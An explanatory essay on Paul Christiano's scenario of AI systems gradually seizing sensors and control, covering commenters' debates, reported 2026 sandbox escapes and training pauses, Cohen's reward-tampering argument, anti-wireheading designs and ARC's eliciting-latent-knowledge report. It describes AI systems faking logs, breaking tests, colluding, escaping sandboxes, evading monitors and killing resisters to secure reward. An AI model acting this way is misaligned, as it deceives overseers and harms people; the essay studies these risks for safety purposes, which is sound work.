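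Two features of the story make a joint halt hard to negotiate. First, a halt requires inspections, and by the end people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Governments would therefore have to reach an agreement while human inspectors can still recognise what they are looking at. Second, the boom makes racing look better than it is. In the reports, racing together appears to be going very well, with a payoff of perhaps 10, and a joint halt appears to cost a great deal of wealth. Governments that believed those reports would have no reason to negotiate, even if they trusted each other completely.

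### War, disorder and pace

Another commenter asked why the story contains war games but no major war. He said that wars have been common in history, and that rapid technological change might tempt one side to take a risk, for instance if it thought it could shoot down its enemies' nuclear missiles. He added that seventy years without a major war might be largely luck, and possibly an observer selection effect, since nobody would have survived a war that killed everyone to look back on it.

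Christiano said he had mostly extended the recent trend. He thought a hot war might come before the changes get going, and that the fast part of the story would feel shorter to people than the past seventy years did. He accepted that luck might have played a part, but was extremely sceptical that observer selection should change what we conclude from the record.

The absence of a war is much less surprising if the story is short. A crude estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of at least one war in the next $n$ years, after 70 years without one, at $n/(n+71)$, or about 4% over 3 years and about 30% over 30 years. New weapons could easily raise both figures, which was the commenter's point, so the rule only shows the effect of the story's length.

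Christiano's story allows three years between a "kind of weird" world and runaway growth. That felt a bit fast to him, though his own range of 3 to 30 years depended largely on where one draws the line for "weird". The pace depends on what is technically possible and on politics, including whether competition between the US and China leads to very fast adoption and whether governments would let people build strange, remote factories that everyone only pretends to understand. He thought a much faster change would make the story much scarier and a much slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

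A reader asked whether uploaded brains or enhanced human intelligence would let people keep up for longer. Christiano thought that these technologies, like AI assistants, would both delay the catastrophe and speed up the search for a way out, either competitive AI that is also aligned or an agreement not to deploy unaligned AI. But he thought the delay would be less useful than it sounds, because if runaway growth arrives in 2045 and the catastrophe would otherwise come in 2040, there is little calendar time to gain.

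Whether assistants can save the people in the story depends on how fast the world changes as well as on how good the assistants are. Suppose the amount people have to keep track of is proportional to $1/(2045 - t)$, where $t$ is the year, and passes the limit of what they can follow in 2040. If assistants double that limit, the world passes it in mid-2042. Doubling it again delays this only to late 2043, so a fourfold gain in understanding gives people less than four more years. If the amount instead doubled every year, each doubling of the limit would give people one more year, and they could keep up indefinitely as long as the limit also doubled every year.

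The commenter who asked about war thought society's competence was the story's biggest implausibility, a doubt that Christiano partly shared. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what would stop nations, factions and individuals from driving everyone collectively insane with AI-written propaganda. Christiano answered that by the time AI could cause that kind of trouble, most people would never see hostile content. Automated systems would screen messages and tell readers what effect the sender intended, and senders would often put down a deposit that they would lose if the message did harm. He argued that an AI needs about as much sophistication to recognise a misleading message as to write one, so defenders should be able to keep up.

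Dai doubted that a filter could separate a patient attempt to convert someone from an ordinary conversation about morality, and proposed a version that would flag remarks a person wouldn't naturally make. He worried that this would also punish people for honestly changing their minds. Christiano said he meant to look at the likely effect of a message instead of modelling its sender. He thought the problem, like cybersecurity, might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not particularly hard in principle.

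In the variant where fraud and disorder break out much earlier, people have plenty of reasons to stop, because the harm would show up in account balances and police reports. But the courts, regulators and diplomats needed to organise a halt would be breaking down at the same time. In the main story, society is competent and its institutions work, but nothing alarms them. A halt seems most likely between these two cases, when the harm is obvious and institutions still function.

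### The pauses and refusals of 2026

The events of 2026 look a little like that middle ground. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

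So a leading company stopped alone twice in two months while its rivals carried on, which is evidence against any claim that competition rules out every unilateral pause. It is much weaker evidence against Christiano's claim, which concerns a country that idles its whole automated economy until experts understand it. Stopping for eleven days is a small sacrifice by comparison. Both pauses also followed an escape that people had detected, so they resemble the early part of the story, when warnings still lead to real changes.

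The end of the September pause also resembles the story. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before ending the pause. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that agents could have used to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither group had verified the fixes.

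The most prominent call for a wider slowdown came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. He didn't ask for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan has three steps:

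1. Independent evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators by themselves don't slow anybody down. The steps that would limit speed all depend on other companies or governments, as one would expect if Christiano were right about stopping alone. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back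 releases wouldn't do much in Christiano's story, because AI systems there design their successors before anything reaches a customer.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, sees the race as a product of policy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable. He also notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument works well against commercial pressure, since one government can bind all the companies in its territory, but less well against military pressure, which one government can't regulate away. Amodei is also worried about the money, and in an earlier essay he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", as Quartz reported.

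Amodei insists that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the US and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A country with a nine-month lead can delay by up to nine months in total, through one long stop or a slower pace throughout, before its rival catches up. Delaying alone for a year or two requires a lead of that length, and chip restrictions are a way to lengthen the lead. So "nobody can stop alone" is too strong as a general rule, because a leader can stop for a while. But chip restrictions also give the rival a reason to distrust any invitation to slow down together.

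Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing reacted along those lines, dismissing Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". It adds that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

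In November Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI, and called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch. In Christiano's story, the US defence establishment is scared, and its top priority is for the boom to go as fast at home as in China. Trump's line about winning AI fits that priority. But at the summit he objected that joint rules would stifle the technology, which is closer to the appeal of the boom than to the arms race. At the same summit, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control.

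In September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. None of these would limit how fast either country develops AI, but they could help build the confidence that a joint halt would need, and a shared way of testing models is a small start on inspection.

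Some people are also pressing for stronger measures. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning against a "handover" of society to AI, and the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In the same month, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. People in 2026 are much less contented than the people in Christiano's story, perhaps because they have already had the break-ins and escapes but don't yet have the beautiful homes that people in the story enjoy.

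US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. In Christiano's story, humans are also in charge of the army and the companies. Chief executives decide what to delegate, and they can talk as if they understand their businesses because AI assistants supply their talking points.

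## The failed watchdogs and the seizure of the sensors

In Christiano's story, chief executives get their talking points from AI but can ask other AI systems whether they are true. People train watchdogs, AI systems that look for danger and explain it, and for a time these lead to real changes. A watchdog might report that a mining company is stockpiling motors for military drones and explain how the purchases fit a pattern that could one day cause trouble. People check the explanation, find it sound and stop the company.

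Eventually people can't tell the true warnings from the false ones. Some warnings were false from the start, because a system trained to find frightening stories will find them. Christiano describes a gradual transition in which all of the stories become meaningless. The watchdogs can always produce a story that sounds frightening, and people have long been numb to them.

Investigating the warnings doesn't settle anything. Some auditing systems report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. When people take the factory apart, they find huge numbers of robots and components that make no sense to them. They can trace a part through the supply chain, but they can't work out what it is for.

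### How much a warning is worth

A watchdog can become useless without ever missing a real plot. Suppose people receive 10,000 charges and 100 of them are real. The watchdog flags all 100, plus 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 595 flags. About 17% of the flagged charges are real, so inspectors have to open about six files to find one plot. That is a good use of their time if they can recognise a plot, but if they can't, the flags don't help them.

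Now suppose the watchdog flags everything. It still catches every real plot, but only 1% of the flagged charges are real, and people knew that before they asked. An auditor that clears every charge also leaves them at 1%. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, gives the general form:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{false})}$$

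The last fraction is 1/0.05 = 20 for the good watchdog and 1 for the one that flags everything. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the watchdog is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

To keep that fraction at 20, developers need somebody to mark each flag as right or wrong. Once people can't do this, a watchdog gets the same reward for a convincing false warning as for a true one. People can't settle the question by acting on a warning and seeing what happens, because they see no disaster if the warning was false or if it was true and they prevented the trouble. Developers could plant harmless plots and reward the watchdogs that find them. This should keep the watchdogs useful against plots of that kind, but it doesn't cover kinds that nobody thought to plant.

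Christiano counts these watchdogs as misaligned because they frighten or comfort people according to what people asked for, and none of them honestly explains what is going on. An aligned watchdog would explain to people, as well as it could, how the sensors might become corrupted and advise them on policies to prevent it. The explanation might be incomplete, but people would at least know that the watchdog was trying to inform them.

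### Why no inspector exposes the plot

A commenter asked why some inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the other machines' preparations. Seizing every camera in the world without a mistake takes a lot of work, and a single whistleblower could ruin it.

Christiano replied that if a demonstration of the plot made sense to people, they would hardly need a conflict between AI systems to get one, because they would already be training some systems to explain risks to them. The plan therefore has to be one that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out all its flaws. He suggested a few ways this could happen:

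- The plan might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways or that other machines build covertly.
- It might depend on how many computer systems interact, which people can't work out, and which they could test only at enormous cost because they lack the machines' intuition.
- It might involve new AI systems, designed by AI, whose behaviour people can't check except by looking at predictions of it.

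He added that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. He expected events to become this hard to follow eventually, but he thought it more likely that AI systems would have enough time before then to solve alignment or to help people move to some new world order.

His reply leaves out demonstrations, which people could use as evidence without understanding how they work. An inspector could announce that at noon it will make a certain camera show an empty street. If people standing in the crowded street see an empty one on the screen, they know that somebody can fake that camera's pictures, even if they don't know how. Christiano acknowledged that there was a lot to say about the tools people would have for getting around the problem, but he didn't go through them.

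A demonstration like this would probably lead to a repair, much as the early frauds did. It wouldn't prove that thousands of machines plan to use such flaws together, since an honest security test would produce the same evidence. Still, a hundred such demonstrations would give people a good, understandable reason to worry. So the story works only if the plan is opaque and the inspectors keep quiet. An inspector that cares only about its own record might well keep quiet, because a successful seizure would leave it with a perfect record that nobody could correct.

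### The seizure

In the end, the system for detecting problems breaks down completely. Machines insert security flaws into the sensors and disrupt the communications systems. They physically destroy other sensors, moving so quickly that they are hard to detect. They take over the data centres and permanently replace the training data with images of the best possible news. If people try to intervene, the machines stop or kill them.

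Christiano told Critch that the machines that build and defend the sensor networks insert many of the networks' flaws, for attackers who intend to "cooperate" by avoiding any appearance of trouble. The drones in the war game made a similar bargain over a single city.

The concern that an AI might harm the people who determine its reward predates Christiano's story. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score, and warned that an agent whose reward depends on a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that human. In Christiano's story, people judge the machines through cameras and audits all over the world, so the machines have to take control on the same scale.

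### Why systems that want good reports would do this

These systems train on judgments made in hindsight, so if a system fakes one camera for a day and somebody discovers it the next month, its score ends up lower than if it had faked nothing. To improve the score, the faking has to last, so the system must also deal with everyone who might later correct the record.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a range of ways for an AI system to earn reward without doing the job. It can flatter people, write code that breaks the simple tests people run on it, create false logs, or replace the program that engineers use to log in to a server so that they can't find out remotely what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower humanity together, and then it no longer matters whether people would like to change the ratings later. He thought that for a system trying only to avoid an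 eventual low rating, anything less extreme is probably a mistake, because people will find it and penalise it.

Some invented numbers show how this could lead to a sudden change after years of good behaviour. Suppose a system's score can reach 1 each year and it cares about the next 100 years. Honest work earns 0.95 a year, or 95 in total. A seizure of the sensors earns 100 if it succeeds, and if it fails people shut the system down and it earns nothing. If the chance of success is $s$, the seizure is better when

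$$100s > 95$$

which means when $s$ is above 95%. At 10% or 90%, the system works just as honestly as one that would never consider a seizure. If people add a penalty of 900 for a failed attempt, the condition becomes $100s - 900(1-s) > 95$, and the threshold rises to 99.5%. A larger penalty can move the threshold closer to certainty but never past it.

Seizing the sensors raises the system's score by only 5 points out of 100 here, because the reports people get during the boom are already excellent. The small gain gives people little protection. Harm to them lowers the score only if somebody records it, so the system doesn't weigh that harm against the gain.

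The same reasoning explains why the seizure leaves no trace. If a plan for taking power would show up in the machines' forecasts, people avoid it or other machines stop it, so the only plans left are those that don't show up. Such a plan has to cover every place where evidence could appear. If machines faked the camera footage but left people free, a witness could add a true account to the record. If they changed the stored data but left the cameras working, new pictures would contradict it. So they seize the cameras, the data and the witnesses at about the same time.

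Christiano also mentions a variant with a less ambitious system, which only wants the copy of itself that receives training data to get a good score. It would only need to seize the computers it runs on, so it wouldn't have to wait until it could take every sensor at once. He thought people had more technical ways to avoid this variant and the treacherous one, but that adding sensors or making them tougher would help much less against them.

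### What happens to the people

A reader asked how bad the ending was supposed to be. The machines might kill only those who resist and let everyone else go on consuming and rating goods, or they might have no reason to keep people around and gradually replace them.

Christiano wrote that the machines may kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors, since this is likely to be the easiest way to deal with them. The machines may instead set aside a negligible part of their resources to keep people alive and happy but without any power.

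He suggested a few motives for the second possibility, such as niceness or moral pluralism, meaning that the machines give some weight to values other than their own. Another was acausal trade, a hypothetical bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other. The machines might believe that much of their influence comes from worlds where people did solve alignment and are now running simulations of machines like them. Those people might be willing to give up a little of what they have in return for the machines sparing the people in the story. Christiano offered this speculative idea only as an example of a possible motive.

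Neither possibility involves hatred of people, and a machine can have a perfect score whether people are alive or dead. It mainly needs them to be unable to change the record.

### Whether the story has a dramatic turn

The story ends in catastrophe, but readers can easily remember it as one in which nothing dramatic happens. One reader compared it to club music where the bass always seems about to drop but the pitch just keeps rising. Christiano wrote that the catastrophe doesn't really feel surprising to experts who think about it by the time it happens, and that there was no sudden event people could have avoided if they had known.

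The story supports the claim that no report shows a turn, because the machines would have forecast any catastrophe a camera could record, and people would have avoided it. It also supports the claim that no single decision near the end could have saved people, because even with advance warning they had no way to build better sensors quickly enough.

Christiano told Critch that people could have avoided this outcome in many ways. They could have learned to build aligned systems, or seen the problem coming and made deals to prevent it. The joint halt he discussed with another commenter is one such deal. They could also have had smarter and more forward-looking leaders in more of their institutions, or a strong and competent world government. These choices come early, while people still understand the machines, so the mistake probably happens well before the seizure.

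Machines in the story smash sensors at high speed, seize buildings and kill people, which contradicts the claim that there is no violence. Somebody standing next to a data centre would see a dramatic turn. Christiano's point is that people who learn about the world from reports would not, and by then they include almost everyone who could have done something about it.

### Why many systems would act together

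In the world Christiano described in his 2023 talk, AI systems write most code, run most investment firms and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single rogue system couldn't seize the sensors there, because the others would oppose it or flag the problem so that people could correct it. He thought that even in good futures, AI systems would at some point be able to take over if they all acted together. The danger therefore depends on whether they would all want to at the same time.

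Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable states. In one, people are basically in control, and each AI system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it doesn't. In the other, people have no control, and each system expects the others to join in, so it doesn't fear them. A takeover makes sense for one system only if the rest will take part, so the same systems with the same goals could end up in either state.

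Christiano described several things that could move the world from the first state to the second:

- A shock such as a war could make it harder for people to notice problems or respond to them, and give cover for strange events.
- Some systems could judge that a takeover will probably succeed and start to misbehave. This makes the world stranger and a loss of human control more likely, so more systems join in and each grabs its own source of reward.
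- Systems could tell each other that the time is right, as people planning a revolt do.

He also argued that the good state becomes less stable as a takeover becomes easier, because fewer defectors are enough to start the change. The outcome can depend on a single system. Suppose there are ten systems, of which one would defect alone, another would join after seeing one defector, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. When the first defects, all ten do. If the system that needed to see one defector needed to see two instead, the first would defect alone, the other nine would help people correct it, and everybody would conclude that good AI keeps bad AI in check. Both groups would have looked equally well behaved until the first defection.

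The argument relies on systems having similar faults. If developers train their best systems in much the same way, a takeover may become attractive to all those systems at once. If the systems wanted very different things, some would probably lose from a takeover and resist it. When an audience member asked whether a takeover might happen first in one country, such as North Korea, Christiano answered that it depends on what the systems want. Systems that would love to control one computer for 30 seconds would cause small, local failures, which would give people great evidence unless developers simply trained out the small failures.

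He called the outcomes in the talk speculative but fairly plausible, and thought their probability was more like tens of percent than very high. He also thought that if the problem was real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance.

The AI systems in the 2021 story aren't all on one team. When a commenter asked why they don't fight each other as well as the humans, Christiano said that they do so all the time in ordinary ways, such as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for the same customers. He had no strong view on whether the systems would coordinate explicitly, but he expected that where many of them would prefer an outcome in which people are deluded, they would bring it about.

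Christiano's assumption of "correct" generalisation makes such outcomes easier to find. Two chains can't both sell the same customer lunch, but faked records can show both having their best quarter ever. Systems that care about the records can therefore stop competing once they control them, while systems that wanted actual customers would have to keep competing.

### A formal argument that agents would seize their reward

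Christiano assumes that his systems want good-looking results. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to behave similarly even if people could perfectly measure what they wanted. They consider reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which of its actions lead to high reward.

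Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between zero and one that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards with either of two models. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. So far the two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit the past rewards equally well.

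The agent can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If it writes 1 on the paper while the box shows 0.6, it receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera sees.

The test is worth making only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being true, and making the test loses it one point of reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 each time from then on, so over $n$ later rewards the test gains $0.01 \times 0.4 \times n$ on average. That exceeds the one-point loss when $n$ is above 250. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards won't make the test, while one that cares about the next million will expect to gain about 4,000.

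Holding up a piece of paper isn't enough to secure the reward, because people would remove it and shut the agent down. To get the highest possible reward for a very long time, the agent has to make sure nobody can interfere. When the interviewer suggested that it could seal off its surroundings, Cohen asked, "But what if a comet comes?" The agent would keep using energy to cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because its objective gives it no reason to save energy. According to the University of Oxford's summary, such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave them none for growing food.

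The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it can gain by finding out more.
3. Its training hasn't given it a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would let it take control.
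6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

If its assumptions all hold, the argument also answers the whistleblower objection. Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that systems guarding people against a very advanced agent would also seize their own reward if they could. The advanced agent could offer to arrange the highest possible reward for all of them in return for their silence. He thought two equally strong rivals would make a similar deal, since a defence against comets would protect both their rewards and a fight would put them at risk.

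The interviewer asked what would happen if developers gave one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen thought the balance would be very unstable, because either agent could win as soon as it gained some advantage, such as the trust of the people they were both advising. That seems a fair worry about two agents that must stay exactly matched. It is weaker against many inspectors that developers reward for different things, because a bribe would have to suit all of them.

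### Critics of the formal argument

Some critics dispute that advanced agents would care about reward. The interviewer put to Cohen an argument from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of a litter of ten dogs. A breeder picks the dog that does a task best, breeds from it, and repeats this for generations. The dogs get better at the task, but they never receive treats, so they have no reason to want them. If reward works like the breeder's choice, it shapes agents from outside, and they need not pursue it.

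Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out early in each game what raises the score, so it has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal. It can then tamper with that observation, whatever the observation is called.

In a written discussion of the argument, a commenter replied with the example of a monk who may understand that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change his goals. An agent could likewise chase high scores for some other reason, such as a liking for games. Cohen thought the reason made no difference, just as one could predict, without knowing his motive, that Edward Snowden would go to jail if he tried to enter the White House.

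Cohen's reply works for an agent that pursues its score, but an agent might, like the monk, use the score to learn what to do and still decline to fake it. Whether training produces such an agent depends mostly on the third assumption. Cohen accepted that the assumption can fail, for instance in an agent that has only played chess. For that agent, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet and a computer. He expects the bias to disappear in agents that have to understand cameras and computers to do their work, which seems plausible. But even if an agent finds the proximal model easy to state, it may have learned other habits before it could use that model. The honest investment adviser that learned from penalties that fraud is wrong would be an example.

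Cohen has also estimated at least a 39% chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives by 2070. To get this figure, he added up generous probabilities for every path to survival he could think of, as if the paths never overlapped. He gave only a 10% chance that every careless developer's agents would happen to break one of the assumptions. These probabilities are personal judgments about events nobody has observed, and the estimate could be too high if he missed a path to survival.

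### Designs that would remove the incentive

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word "wireheading" for tampering with the measurement process and treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Developers can reduce other reward hacking by designing better objectives, but to prevent wireheading, they need systems that don't control their own reward signals and can't gain control of them. In the magic box example, the box is perfect, but the agent attacks the camera.

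One way to meet this need is to make the agent short-sighted. Cohen suggested putting the agent and a human operator in a sealed room and having the agent care only about reward it gets before the operator leaves. The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator for a good rating, but it wouldn't care about what happened outside afterwards. People would learn what they could from the operator and then start another session. This approach gives up the long-term planning that Christiano's story treats as necessary to compete.

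A second design keeps long-term planning and makes the agent pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that considers every sufficiently plausible model of the world and values each plan by the worst prediction among them:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the reward that the model $\nu$ predicts for it, and $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is a set of plausible models that grows as the agent becomes more pessimistic. Suppose that reward is whatever the camera records under one model, and how satisfied the operators are under another. Seizing the camera might earn 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, so the agent values it at its worst case, 0. The agent prefers honest work that earns 0.9 under both models, so it never runs the experiment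 with the paper. This depends on the second model being plausible enough to stay in the set, and an agent that refuses anything new because of its worst case may not be very useful.

Developers could also penalise a plan before the agent carries it out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that people can't control the reward once an agent has replaced the reward function, but they can give a negative reward for planning to replace it. In Christiano's story, people already use forecasts to rule out threats to auditors in this way, but they can't rule out a plan too strange for them to recognise as a threat.

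*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that nothing in principle prevents an advanced system built to maximise reward from finding such exploits, and sets out design principles for avoiding them. In one design, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. By itself this wouldn't protect the cameras in Christiano's story, because the machines could leave the function unchanged and feed it false pictures.

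### Whether something else would go wrong first

Wei Dai found the ending implausible because the story doesn't explain why a more likely disaster doesn't happen first. One disaster he had in mind was AI-written propaganda, which Christiano expected automatic filters to handle. Dai also expected safety researchers to use AI to improve alignment, for instance by having AI advisers criticise each other's proposals. He thought this would produce a series of "improved" methods, one of which would eventually lock in a wrong answer to some philosophical problem or have some other fault much subtler than seizing cameras.

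Christiano answered that researchers in the story do use such methods, or better ones developed by then, and that it isn't clear whether any of them change the main course of events. The machines in the story are the product of those methods. He agreed that the story was a little pessimistic about the immediate problem, if Dai's view was that people would solve it and then fail at a later one.

Dai then explained what he meant by locking in a mistake. People might lose the ability to reason towards the truth about philosophical questions, because AI-driven arguments had made them insane or because they relied on very persuasive advisers who also lacked that ability. Or they might ask AI to keep their present values from drifting, even though they can't tell drift from moral progress. Christiano accepted that a society protected in this way might not develop as it would want to, but thought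 this problem was largely separate from alignment.

He also thought most of it would come later. During the few years of the story, people would be trying to put off hard questions about what is right until the rapid change was over. He mainly worried that they might not manage to. They might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them from any manipulation that came with the arguments. People could then lose their judgment while every camera was still accurate, and the story's society, which handles AI so competently, might not last until the end.

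## The diamond in the vault and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

People in Christiano's story learn about the world through sensors, and they lose once machines control the sensors. The machines must have a fairly accurate picture of events, because they couldn't fool every camera without knowing what the cameras would otherwise show. If people could access that picture directly, they could learn that somebody had tampered with a camera without looking through another one.

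In December 2021, eight months after Christiano posted the story, his Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on this idea. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows about events that no camera shows. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Knowledge is latent if a model relies on it to make good predictions but doesn't state it.

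The report doesn't mention the story by name, but the two are closely related. The story ends when people can no longer use sensors to tell good worlds from worlds that merely look good, and a solution to ELK would give people knowledge that doesn't come through the sensors. The report also describes a scenario much like the story's ending, in which AI systems build a complicated factory in Tanzania and people can't tell whether it makes tiny drones that will try to kill everyone and rewrite the world's data centres to record the highest possible reward.

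### The SmartVault

The report's main example is the much smaller SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its owner watches the room through a camera, but operating all of the building's sensors, locks and other devices is too complicated for the owner, who therefore builds an AI system modeled on the unaligned benchmark. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and a planner searches for the actions whose video people should rate highest.

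The owner can follow some of the action sequences, but others are so long and strange that the owner can judge them only by the video. Suppose bolting the doors keeps the diamond on its pedestal 90% of the time. Another plan lets in a thief who takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it over the lens, and the camera shows a diamond 99.9% of the time. With these invented numbers, the planner chooses the photograph.

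The predictor could forecast that second video correctly only if something inside it represented the photograph. Otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. So Christiano and colleagues think it makes sense to say that the predictor knows the diamond is gone, though they have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases like this one.

If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond was still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, the owner would give the photograph plan a bad rating, even without understanding how the trick worked. The question is also easy to pose, because it concerns a physical object and not what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

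### The direct translator and the human simulator

The owner adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI could run the vault for a while, and any tampering it tried would be easy to spot, so people could label what happened. The owner then hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something that people can't follow.

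*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this approach as plausible at first sight. To show how it could fail, the paper assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend on which, that gives probabilities for the unobserved variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

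A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It searches the points in space and reports that the diamond is in the thief's pack. A human simulator takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them, so it wrongly reports that the diamond is on the pedestal.

People judge the training questions correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers on them, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says the AI would then decide for inscrutable reasons or just flip a coin. The choice wouldn't be quite random, since training methods tend to favour some kinds of solution, such as simpler ones. Much of the work on ELK tries to make that tendency favour the direct translator.

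### Ten wrong labels

The problem is worse if people mislabel some of the training questions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 labels are wrong because the footage fooled the labeller. The direct translator answers every question correctly, so it disagrees with those 10 labels. The human simulator predicts the labeller's mistakes and repeats them, so it matches every label. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the simulator.

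A labeling error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most purposes, but here almost any error counts against the direct translator. If each label independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, all 10,000 are right only about 37% of the time. At one in 100,000, they are all right about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that the tolerable error rate depends on data efficiency. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, people can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, but if training takes a billion examples, they may need an error rate of around one in a billion.

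They suggest several ways to cope:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some other answer is better.
- Train AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong, so that labellers can skip doubtful cases.
- Find the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, and check them again or throw them out.

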